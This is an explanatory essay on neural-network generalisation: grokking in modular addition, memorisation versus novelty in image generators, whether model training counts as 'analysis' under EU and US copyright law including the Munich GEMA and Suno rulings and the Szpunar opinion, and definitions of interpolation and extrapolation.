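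The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network finds the sum from the line closest to the midpoint, like finding a slice of pizza. This fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

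We can tell the methods apart because a network using the pizza method should be less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle, while distance shouldn't affect one using the clock method. Zhong and colleagues found this effect of distance in the simplified network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the usual check, how much of the variation in scores a formula explains, can't separate the methods by itself, because each formula explains 81% of the variation in scores made with the other. The paper also tested for the effect of distance in networks trained with several learning rules, and all of them matched the clock.

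McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. They compare it with a theorem about remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a range of possible answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and only the right answer fits the responses of all the neurons. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' measurements, because two programs can follow the same general plan but differ in their steps. Whether they use "the same method" depends on how much detail we include.

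*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in a simpler type of network. Each neuron gives a noisy signal based on one circle, and the noise cancels out when the network adds up hundreds of these signals. The paper also explains how the circles form. Each neuron's random starting parameters contain a little of every step size, and training strengthens the step sizes that start out strongest and best aligned until one dominates. The starting parameters therefore help determine which circles the network ends up with.

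*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) suggests that the general method may be partly present even in networks that never generalise. Swaroop trained networks on sums modulo 97 after making 30% of the training answers wrong. They got only 0.4% of new sums right. He then measured the step size and starting angle of the wave in each neuron's parameters, and replaced the parameters with perfect waves of the same kind. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. But Swaroop supplied the perfect waves himself, and the original networks could not use what they had learned to answer new sums. His result shows that training had left information about the method in the parameters, but not that the networks had learned to add.

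These studies agree that the networks use repeating waves to turn addition into something like movement around a circle, but they disagree about the shape of the waves and how the networks combine them. None of them found that a generalising network was looking up stored answers.

### Why the delay happens

There are good reasons not to read the delay as a sudden insight, although this resemblance is partly why it attracted so much attention. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in much simpler statistical methods, including linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from networks trained on arithmetic.

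*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* attributes the delay to a network memorising its training data much faster than it finds the general method. In these experiments, the range of network sizes that consistently showed a delay shrank as the tables got larger. For the three largest tables, modulo 193, 197 and 199, no network size showed it in all ten runs. A larger table takes longer to memorise, which gives the network more time to find the general method.

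Researchers also disagreed about whether the delay requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues' network for division did. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Without weight decay, some networks begin to generalise and then stop because of rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so once a network gives its training answers very high scores, the computer can round the remaining loss to zero. Training then has no loss left to reduce, even though the network could still improve on new cases.

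### Delayed generalisation in language models

Unlike these small networks, language models train on much of their text only once or a few times, and nobody divides that text neatly into training and test examples. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for the same delay by counting how many training examples a language model had memorised at each stage and comparing this with its test scores. The model memorised different material at different times, rather than memorising most of its data and then suddenly generalising. Within groups of related training examples and test questions, however, the test scores rose after the loss on the training examples had levelled off.

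In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For a given stretch of training, they separated the pairs whose critical phrase had appeared in the training text from those whose phrase had not. For five kinds of grammatical rule, models improved on the unseen phrases later than on the seen ones. After this improvement, the models' internal activity also predicted more accurately whether a sentence was grammatical.

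Both studies fit the idea that language models learn particular cases before they learn the pattern behind them. But the evidence is weaker than it is for addition. A phrase that is new to a model may still closely resemble many it has seen, and neither study identifies the method the model uses. For addition, researchers identified the clock method and could test it by removing its parts.

### Why image generators do not only copy

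The puzzle is even sharper for image generators, because a network that did its training task perfectly would never make a new picture. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Estimating the noise in a corrupted image amounts to estimating the clean image underneath. If the only possible clean images are those in the training data, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is an average of them, each weighted by how likely it is to be the one under the noise.

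Suppose that each image is a single pixel and the training data contain two images, with brightness −1 and 1. The network receives a noisy pixel with brightness 0.2. If the noise typically shifts brightness by about 1, the probability that the original image was the first is about 40%, and the probability that it was the second is about 60%. The best estimate is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. If the noise typically shifts brightness by only 0.2, the probability of the second image is over 99.99%, and the best estimate is almost exactly 1. As the noise decreases, a perfect network's estimate would therefore approach one of the training images, and its final output would be a copy of that image.

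Researchers have observed diffusion models copying in this way, but the models also make pictures that resemble nothing in their training data. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, found that the size of the training set can determine whether a model copies or makes new pictures. They divided a collection of face photographs into two sets with none in common, removed duplicates, and trained a network on each set. They then started both networks from the same random noise.

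| Photographs in each set | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of photographs from their own sets |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training photograph, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face from both networks |

With 100,000 photographs, the face that both networks produced didn't resemble the closest photographs in either set. The two sets had no photographs in common, so the face can't be a copy that both networks had stored. They must have learned something that the two sets share. This is better evidence of generalisation than a good average score on new photographs, because changing every item in the training data made almost no difference to the result.

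The two networks had the same design, so they could share the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show that they learned what faces are really like. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this, and define generalisation only as independence from the particular training set. They also found that their networks favour patterns that run along edges and across smooth surfaces. These patterns suit photographs, but the networks kept using them on artificial images where they worked poorly. Some of what the two networks share therefore comes from their design rather than from the photographs.

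The figure of 100,000 photographs applies to these networks and these small images. A larger network can store more, so it would probably need more photographs before it stopped copying. A generator trained on a huge collection could still copy the pictures that appear in it most often, as language models do with famous passages, while making new pictures most of the time.

### Pictures as mosaics

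Kamb and Ganguli asked what stops real networks from reaching the perfect solution. They studied convolutional networks, which process an image through small windows. Each part of the output therefore depends only on nearby pixels, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. Kamb and Ganguli worked out mathematically what the best possible network would do under these two limits.

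| Limit on the network | Pictures the best possible network would make |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Treats patches the same everywhere | Copies, possibly shifted |
| Sees only nearby pixels | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

A network that uses only nearby pixels can't identify which whole image it should restore. One region may match a patch from one training image while a distant region matches a patch from another. Neighbouring regions overlap, so they have to be consistent, and the result looks continuous. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches, so a modest collection of images can produce a vast number of new pictures.

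The formula also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, and compared the results pixel by pixel. On four collections of small images, the formula typically explained 94–96% of the variation in the pixels for the best network on each collection. They adjusted only one setting to match the trained networks, the size of the patches at each stage. The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw figures with three arms, a well-known fault. Late in the process, the patches are small and distant regions no longer affect each other, so nothing prevents an extra arm.

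This is the best evidence for the claim that image generators only remix their training data. For these networks, the claim is close to literally true, because someone with the training images and the formula could work out most of a new picture without running the network or assuming that it knows anything about shirts or faces.

But how informative the claim is depends on the size of the pieces. A picture made by joining half of one face to half of another is clearly a remix, but nobody would call a digital photograph a remix just because the colour of each pixel has appeared in other photographs. Kamb and Ganguli's patches shrink during the process, from large ones that settle the general layout to small ones that fill in the details. The networks also have to select patches that fit together, which depends on regularities in the images, such as how edges continue from one patch to the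 next.

The mosaic theory and Kadkhodaie and colleagues' results may describe the same behaviour. Two sets of 100,000 faces will contain almost identical small patches of skin, hair and background, so mosaics made from either set could look the same. Kadkhodaie and colleagues would say that such a network has learned the general structure of the images, a critic could say that it is pasting patches together, and both could be accurate. But the formula compares the picture with every training patch each time it runs, while the trained network has only its parameters, so it gets nearly the same result without searching through the training images.

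The theory works less well for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, trained on CIFAR10, the formula typically explained 77% of the variation. Kamb and Ganguli found that attention helped turn the patches into recognisable objects, which local mosaics often fail to form. Mixing nearby patches therefore explains much of what this network did, but not how it made the parts of an object fit together.

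## Whether training counts as analysing the data

Through training, a network can learn a method for adding numbers, or learn to make new pictures from small patches that fit together. Whether this makes training a kind of analysis depends on what "analyse" means. Statisticians, art historians and copyright lawyers all use the word, and what counts as analysis for one may not count for the others.

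### Estimating regularities

In statistics, analysing data means separating it into parts and estimating its regularities. Linear regression is a standard example. Suppose an art historian wants to know whether a painter's pictures became darker over his career. She scores the brightness of four of them from 0 to 100, and a computer fits a straight line to the scores.

| Years into career | Brightness | Brightness on the line | Difference |
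|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 69.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 63 | 64.5 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 61 | 59.5 | +1.5 |
| 30 | 54 | 54.5 | −0.5 |

The line is brightness = 69.5 − 0.5 × years. The computer finds the two numbers in this formula that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the line, which here is 5. The squared differences between the four scores and their average, 62, add up to 130. The trend therefore accounts for 125 of the 130, or about 96% of the variation.

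Training a neural network is the same general kind of calculation, with billions of adjustable numbers instead of two. If "analyse" means estimating regularities, training usually analyses its data. But so does a program that splits sentences into word pairs and counts them in a table to estimate how often one word follows another. Such a table can't produce "the dog ran" from the three sentences in the earlier example. Someone who says that training analyses millions of works may therefore be right in this sense and still have said very little about what the model can do.

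Training also doesn't guarantee finding the regularity we have in mind. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted even random labels, which had no connection with the photographs. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised sums during its first 1,400 passes and only later learned to add them. To find out what training has extracted from the data, we have to examine or test the trained network.

### Asking a question and holding a finding

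The art historian's regression is part of a longer process that people also call analysis. She started with a question, decided that measuring brightness was a good way to answer it, and drew a conclusion about the painter. The computer would have fitted the same line if the same four numbers had been temperatures in a cooling room.

She can also doubt the result. If she learns that the later pictures hung above a fireplace for a century, she may suspect that soot darkened them, and ask a restorer to clean them before she measures again. The regression can't reveal this possibility, because the data contain nothing about soot. In this sense, analysis is an inquiry in which someone asks a question, looks for an answer, and reaches a finding that she can defend or give up. It doesn't require statistics, since another historian might reach the same conclusion by looking at the pictures for a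 week.

Training resembles analysis only slightly. The loss function defines something like a question, such as which token comes next, and the parameters store something like an answer. But the training procedure has no way to assess whether the question was a good one or to gather evidence from outside its data. The developers can do both, but their own questions are often about how well the model performs rather than what training has extracted from a particular novel.

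Nanda and colleagues' work shows how much estimation and inquiry can differ. When training ended, their network could add, but nobody knew how it did so. The researchers then asked how, proposed an answer and tested it. If analysis means inquiry, the researchers did the analysis in this case, and they analysed the network.

One could object that people often hold findings they can't state. A child who says "the cats sleep" and never "the cats sleeps" has learned a rule of English, although she may be unable to explain it and never set out to discover it. Perhaps a model holds what it learned in training in the same way. If so, training could give a model knowledge without being an inquiry. Whether a model knows anything in this way depends on what its internal states represent, which we can't settle by defining "analyse".

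A deployed system can also do things that the training procedure can't. If the historian gives her question to a chatbot that can run code, it might choose the regression, find that one picture fits the line badly, and ask her whether anyone has cleaned that picture. The system would then have carried out several steps of an inquiry, although the question was hers. Someone can therefore deny that training is an inquiry and still accept that the trained system can take part in one.

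### The European definition

"Analyse" has a third sense in law, because European copyright law sometimes lets people copy protected works to analyse them. Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive (Directive (EU) 2019/790) requires member states to allow copying for "text and data mining". The person making the copies must have lawful access to the works, and copyright holders can opt out by reserving their rights.

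Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". The technique must be meant to generate information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". The definition is partly circular, since it describes an analytical technique as one that analyses. But it doesn't require anyone to have a question about the works, or to read or understand the resulting information.

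| Activity | Does it estimate regularities? | Does someone ask a question and hold a finding? | Does it fit the EU definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting word pairs in digital text | Yes | Only if someone uses the counts to answer a question | Almost certainly |
| Fitting a line to the brightness scores | Yes | Yes, the historian | Probably |
| Training a network on digital works | Usually, though it may also memorise | Not in the way the historian does | Disputed |
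| Studying paintings by eye | Perhaps, informally | Yes | No, because it isn't automated |

A computer has to copy a work before it can process it, so the law has to specify which kinds of processing are allowed. The historian who studies paintings by eye doesn't need the exception, because looking at a picture doesn't copy it.

An earlier German case shows that even a simple technique may qualify as analysis. The dispute involved a photographer's picture and LAION, a collection of images and their descriptions for training AI. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the Hamburg court treated downloading the picture as copying but held that the exception covered it. The court reasoned that checking whether an image matches its description means looking for a correlation. The case was about assembling training data, so a court could accept this reasoning and still treat the training differently.

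Training arguably fits the definition too, because it is automated, works on digital text, and reduces the model's error partly by finding patterns. The definition also leaves open what counts as information, so a set of parameters might qualify. Training might fit even though a chatbot's developer wants a machine that writes, not information about the works. A bank that, to build a fraud detector, searches old emails for signs of fraud also cares more about the detector than about the correlations.

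A stronger objection is that parameters can contain the works themselves. A count of how often a song repeats its title is information about the song, but a stored record of every word is a copy, and it's much less natural to call that the result of an analysis.

According to *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), on the copyright blog IPKat, text and data mining is not the same as AI, and no copyright exception covers all of AI development. Even if training counts as mining, a developer may still need permission for other uses of the works, such as showing them to users.

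### The song lyrics in Munich

The Munich Regional Court had to rule on works that a model had memorised. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data.

Andres Guadamuz, a specialist in copyright law, describes the evidence on his blog TechnoLlama. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search so that ChatGPT couldn't look up the songs, and gave it simple prompts such as a request for the chorus. ChatGPT produced 25 consecutive words of one song and just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken". For some other songs it produced as few as 15 words, along with text it had made up.

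The court decided that the match was too long and too close to be a coincidence, so the model must contain the lyrics. Guadamuz calls the outputs "decidedly underwhelming", and some may be shorter than the 50 tokens that researchers often require as evidence of memorisation. But the prompts named the songs without quoting them, so the case largely avoids Haviv and colleagues' objection that the person recovering a text supplies much of the information.

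On 11 November 2025, the court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and showing them to users were both forms of copying. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that memorisation counted as copying because the lyrics were physically fixed in the model and a user could make them perceptible again through the chatbot. The court did not accept OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, so its answers vary.

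The court also refused to apply the mining exception to the memorised lyrics. It described three phases in building and using a model: collecting works and converting them into machine-readable text, training on that text, and answering prompts. The exception covered the copies made in the first phase. The court thought that extending it to copies inside the model might be friendlier to innovation, but said this was "prohibited in view of the clear wording".

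Lawyers disagree about what this means for training in general. Meese writes that the exception did not apply to the training of the model itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a commentary from a digital policy group, says the judgment confirms that the exception covers training, provided it doesn't lead to memorisation. Guadamuz reads the judgment much the same way. He translates a passage in which the court says that language models generally fall within the exception, and reports that the court did not regard extracting patterns as copying.

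For a model that memorised nothing, these readings may have the same result. Extracting patterns would need no exception if it copied nothing, and the exception would already cover the copies the developer made beforehand. The difference matters more for real models, which memorise some works and not others. According to Guadamuz, the court suggested that the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers can't prevent memorisation with the best available methods. He objects that models don't always memorise, and would judge them by their outputs.

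The measurements of memorisation support part of his objection. Cooper and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books, while one model had memorised two novels almost entirely. A single training run can therefore learn regularities from many songs and memorise the words of a few, so whether the model analysed or copied may differ from song to song. But judging a model only by its outputs has a weakness too, since it may have memorised a song that nobody has yet tried to extract.

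### Whether memorisation is an accident

OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that the company says the ruling misunderstands how its models work. According to OpenAI, the models learn statistical relationships from very large datasets and use these patterns to generate new text, and they store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

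Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) make a related argument in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google. They say training is not in itself copying, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression, though they accept that more evidence would be valuable. But Cooper and Grimmelmann's point about specific patterns applies here too, since a model that learns only patterns can still contain the words of a song.

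*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, offers a different defence. If memorisation is rare and unintended, and the model's main function is not to reproduce works, the law could treat it as incidental, like a painting in the background of a film. This is plausible as a description of what developers want, but less convincing as a description of training, which rewards a correct prediction whether it comes from a general rule or a stored sentence. Memorising a text that is repeated often enough is therefore an ordinary result of training, even if the developer would prefer to avoid it.

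The same Munich court has since ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* summarises the judgment of 31 July 2026, which concerned six well-known musical works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The court again held that the model had memorised the works and that the mining exception did not cover the copies in it. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. Both formats lose some of the original data, but we still say that an MP3 file contains a song.

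An English judge reached a different conclusion in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, and did not find that the company's image generator stored copies of the pictures. The two courts considered different models and evidence, so they do not necessarily disagree about the facts. A court has much less reason to say that a model contains a picture if nobody has recovered one from it.

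### The Advocate General's opinion

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet ruled on any of this, but one of its advisers has given his view. The case began when Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google in Budapest. It claimed that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini had repeatedly reproduced them for users. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

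One of the court's questions addressed the description of training that AI companies prefer. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), the court asked whether training counts as copying even if the model learns by observing and matching linguistic patterns and, if so, whether the mining exception covers it.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar answered on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a solution that the court is free to reject. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He addressed them anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional.

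He treats training as involving copying, so he has to ask whether the text and data mining exception applies. He concludes from the exception's wording, context and purpose that it does, as a general rule. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) quotes him as saying that using protected material to train language models is "freely permitted under the text and data mining exception".

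That permission applies only if the developer has lawful access to the works and the copyright holders haven't opted out. A "three-step test" also confines exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar doesn't think this test rules out training in general, though he would assess cases individually, according to the summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

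Szpunar and the Munich court emphasise different things, but it's not clear how far they contradict each other. Someone could accept that training is usually lawful mining and also hold that a particular model contains an unlawful copy of a song. The two positions would conflict directly if the exception covered every copy that results from training, including a memorised one, or if it stopped before training begins, as Meese's account of the Munich judgment suggests. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled, and it may leave the training questions open if it follows Szpunar's advice to treat them as inadmissible.

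The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had warned the court in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could keep society from enjoying the benefits of AI. This is a real danger with "analyse", because readers could mistake a ruling on the word's legal meaning for a discovery about how models work.

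Szpunar's main advice concerns the deployed system, Gemini, which can retrieve an article from the web while answering a question. This is different from having trained on the article. The court's press release, CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), says that the press publisher's right, which is related to copyright but separate from it, protects an article's form of expression and not the facts it reports. Whether an answer copies the article depends partly on whether it reports only the facts or reuses the wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. It also matters whether the chatbot got round a paywall or another barrier.

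These tests determine who is responsible for the copying, but not who did any analysing, because a company can be legally responsible for what a model does without itself having learned anything from the works. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if copying is part of its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to prevent copying. The Munich court likewise held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics because it controlled the process and users had supplied only simple prompts.

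### Non-expressive use in the United States

American courts decide most of these cases by asking whether a use is "fair". The legal scholar Matthew Sag has argued since 2009 that copying is generally fair if it is "non-expressive", meaning it does not communicate the work's original expression to the public. A plagiarism checker, for example, has to copy essays to compare them, but nobody uses it to read them. A federal appeals court accepted the copying of whole books to make them searchable in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Sag has extended the idea to generative models, except those that reproduce the works they were trained on.

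Rulings from 2025 give this idea only partial support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held that training language models on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for the developer on the evidence before him, but warned that training could often be unlawful because a model's output can compete with the books. He also rejected a comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, because a child can't produce countless competing works. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge ruled against a company that had used legal summaries to train a competing search tool, even though the use was non-expressive in Sag's sense, since the tool did not show users the summaries.

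The US Copyright Office disagreed with the idea itself in a 2025 report. It argued that language models learn how writers select and arrange words, and that this is the essence of expression in language. Sag and the Office differ partly because he is concerned with what reaches the public, while the Office is concerned with what the model takes from the works. A model could learn how novelists build a scene without ever outputting a sentence from their novels.

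### Researchers who reject AI for interpretation

Some qualitative researchers, who study material such as interviews and diaries, object strongly to saying that generative AI analyses anything. In 2025, Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke and others published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, a statement with more than 400 signatories. In reflexive research, researchers treat their own experience as part of the method and examine how it shapes what they see in the material.

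Suppose a researcher interviews twenty nurses about working at night, and fourteen say they are "used to it". A program could group these remarks under the heading "adaptation", which is a reasonable summary of the words. If the researcher has worked nights herself, she might hear resignation in some of them. She would go back to the recordings, check what each nurse had been talking about just before, and consider whether she was reading her own experience into the answers. On Braun and Clarke's view, the researcher creates themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them already present in the interviews.

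The statement gives three reasons for keeping generative AI out of this work. It says these systems work by statistical prediction and so cannot make meaning, that this kind of research should remain a human practice, and that the technology harms the environment and workers. Only the claim about meaning concerns what the systems can do. Someone could accept that a chatbot interprets interviews well and still think people ought to interpret one another's lives, or that the environmental harm is too great.

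The argument about meaning rests on a quick inference from how a system works to what it can't do. Millière and Buckner would call this the redescription fallacy, since we can't tell everything a model learned just from knowing that it was trained to predict text. The signatories could reply that they don't need to know what the model learned, because a reflexive researcher has to examine her own position, and a chatbot has never worked a night shift or had a place in the nurses' world. It can write about its "position", but it wouldn't be describing a life that had shaped its reading.

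This reply is stronger, but it applies to one kind of research. Other qualitative researchers sort interviews into predefined categories and check whether two people sort them the same way. For that task, assigning the right categories matters much more than who assigns them. A chatbot that agreed with careful human coders would be doing what the method requires, whether or not it had a point of view.

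Published replies to the statement have questioned whether researchers must either accept or reject the technology. In *Beyond Binary Positions* (2025), Susanne Friese and colleagues argue for allowing critical and reflexive uses of generative AI. In the example of the nurses, the researcher could ask a chatbot for other readings of "used to it", check each against the recordings, and decide for herself which to defend, so the question and the finding would still be hers.

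That answers the worry that AI must replace the researcher, but part of the original objection still stands, because if the chatbot's readings become analysis only when the researcher has judged them, she is the one who analyses. There is also a practical risk that a fluent summary will lead her to stop reading before she notices the resignation, and she would find it hard to know what she had missed.

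The signatories use "analysis" to mean an inquiry by someone who can interpret the material and take responsibility for that interpretation. When AI companies say their models learn patterns, they mean that the models estimate regularities in the data. The European courts are deciding whether a technique fits a definition that permits copying. Szpunar can therefore be right that the mining exception covers training even if the signatories are right that training involves no interpretation.

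For the same reason, a court that classes training as analysis has not found that the model understood anything. A program that counts how often "the" occurs in a novel probably meets the European definition, but nobody thinks it understands the novel. An actor who understands a play thoroughly still reproduces it when she recites it from memory. The Court of Justice's press release describes language models as networks able to "understand" and generate language, with quotation marks only around "understand".

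## What interpolation and extrapolation mean

"Extrapolate" is as ambiguous as "analyse". For a single number, the meaning is simple. If someone measures the temperature at noon and at 2 pm, estimating it for 1 pm is interpolation, and estimating it for 6 pm is extrapolation. But a photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and it's much less obvious when one photograph lies "between" others. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) offered a definition after a search found none in machine learning, and researchers now use at least four different definitions.

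| What we compare the new case with | It counts as extrapolation if the new case lies |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | Outside the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points |
| Data manifold | Off the thin, curved surface on which natural data seem to lie |
| Training distribution | Outside what the source of the training data normally produces |
| Range of a rule | Beyond the values for which the training data showed the rule |

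Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their convex hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside it, but (3, 3) is outside, even though both of its coordinates are between 0 and 4.

The same answer can count as interpolation under one definition and extrapolation under another. Suppose a program learns to tell the time from the position of the tip of an hour hand, given as two numbers (how far right and how far up). It trains on 1,000 random times between 12 and 2 and between 4 and 6. The tip always lies on a circle, so the circle is the data manifold.

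| New case | Convex hull | Data manifold | Training distribution | Range of times (12 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:17, if not in the training data | Outside | On | Within | Within |
| 3:00 | Outside | On | Beyond | Within |
| 9:00 | Outside | On | Beyond | Beyond |
| A half-length hand pointing at 3 | Inside | Off | Beyond | Within |

The training data includes many clock times close to 1:17, but the hull joins neighbouring training points with straight lines and the circle bulges out beyond those lines, so 1:17 falls outside it. The half-length hand is inside the hull, although no clock in the training data had a hand that short.

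### The convex hull in high dimensions

The best-known argument about the hull is in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021). The paper argues that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside the hull, so models that do well on them must be extrapolating.

This happens because high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the surface. In 100 dimensions, a ball with 90% of another ball's radius has 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of its volume. Random points in the larger ball therefore nearly all lie close to its surface, and a new one will probably fall outside the region the others enclose.

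Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, uses a known bound, that the hull of n points drawn from a ball in d dimensions fills at most n/2^d of the ball. For points drawn evenly from a ball in 100 dimensions, a one-half chance that a new point falls inside the hull therefore requires at least 2^99 training points, or about 6 × 10^29. Balestriero and colleagues state that a new point will probably fall inside once there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, which for d = 100 is 2^50/100, or about 10^13. This number is far too low, because with 10^13 points the chance is less than 10^−17.

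The true number is higher still. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that with about (d/2x)^(d/2) points, the chance approaches e^(−x) as d grows. For a chance of one half, x is about 0.69, which gives roughly 10^93 points when d = 100.

The mistake comes from a 1988 theorem about a different question: how many points we can draw before at least one lies inside the hull of the others. Each of n points has a chance of at most about n/2^d of lying inside that hull, so the chance that at least one does is at most about n²/2^d. This can become large once n reaches about 2^(d/2), just as two people in a small group are likely to share a birthday even though few of them share yours. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case, since it shows that a given point is even less likely to fall inside the hull.

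Photographs have much more structure than random points in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They used a trained network that represents each image as 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
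| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. This seems right, because if nearly every new photograph is outside the hull, being outside can't explain why a network gets some of them wrong. But for the same reason, the result doesn't show that networks extrapolate in any impressive sense. A program that gave each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph would also be extrapolating by this definition. How far a case is outside the hull matters, and *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also found every test image outside, calls the extent "significant yet limited".

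### Interpolation on the manifold

Freeborn describes a different criterion, from the AI researcher François Chollet, which is whether a model interpolates on the data manifold. Averaging a photograph of a face looking left with one of the same face looking right produces a double exposure, which is inside the hull but isn't a photograph of a face. A photograph of the face looking straight ahead is probably outside the hull, but it lies between the two originals on the manifold, because the head passes through that position as it turns smoothly from left to right.

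Balestriero and colleagues considered whether a manifold would help by placing data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of points needed to fill the hull still grew exponentially. However, this only shows that the hull is the wrong way to measure "between" on a curve. The hour hand example shows the same thing in two dimensions.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested Chollet's idea on networks that classify digits and small photographs. Each network's last layer before the answer had 128 numbers. He trained a second network to compress these into a much shorter list and then rebuild them. With eight numbers, or sometimes only four, the classifier stayed about as accurate as before. In this smaller space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training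 images.

One could object that reducing data to fewer dimensions makes points look more enclosed than they are. Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated this with the corners of an eight-dimensional cube. No corner is inside the hull of the others, but standard methods for drawing them in two dimensions put many of them in the middle. The objection is weaker for Bonnasse-Gahot's short lists because they preserved what the classifier needed.

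He also found, in a result that doesn't depend on the hull, that the closer a test image was to training images, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly. This effect was stronger in the better networks. We would expect this if the networks were interpolating, though he tested only fairly simple ones. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions are outside the hull but close to interpolation on the manifold. He expects networks to do badly on inputs off the manifold.

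Another argument is that all networks interpolate because of how we train them. Each training step changes the parameters slightly in response to some examples, so a network's answer to a new input is its answer before training plus a contribution from every training example. An example contributes more if the parameter changes that improve the network's answer to it also affect the answer to the new input. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos published a formula for this in 2020, and Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to the randomised training used in practice. They describe it as a kind of memory, in which the network combines what it has stored about its training examples.

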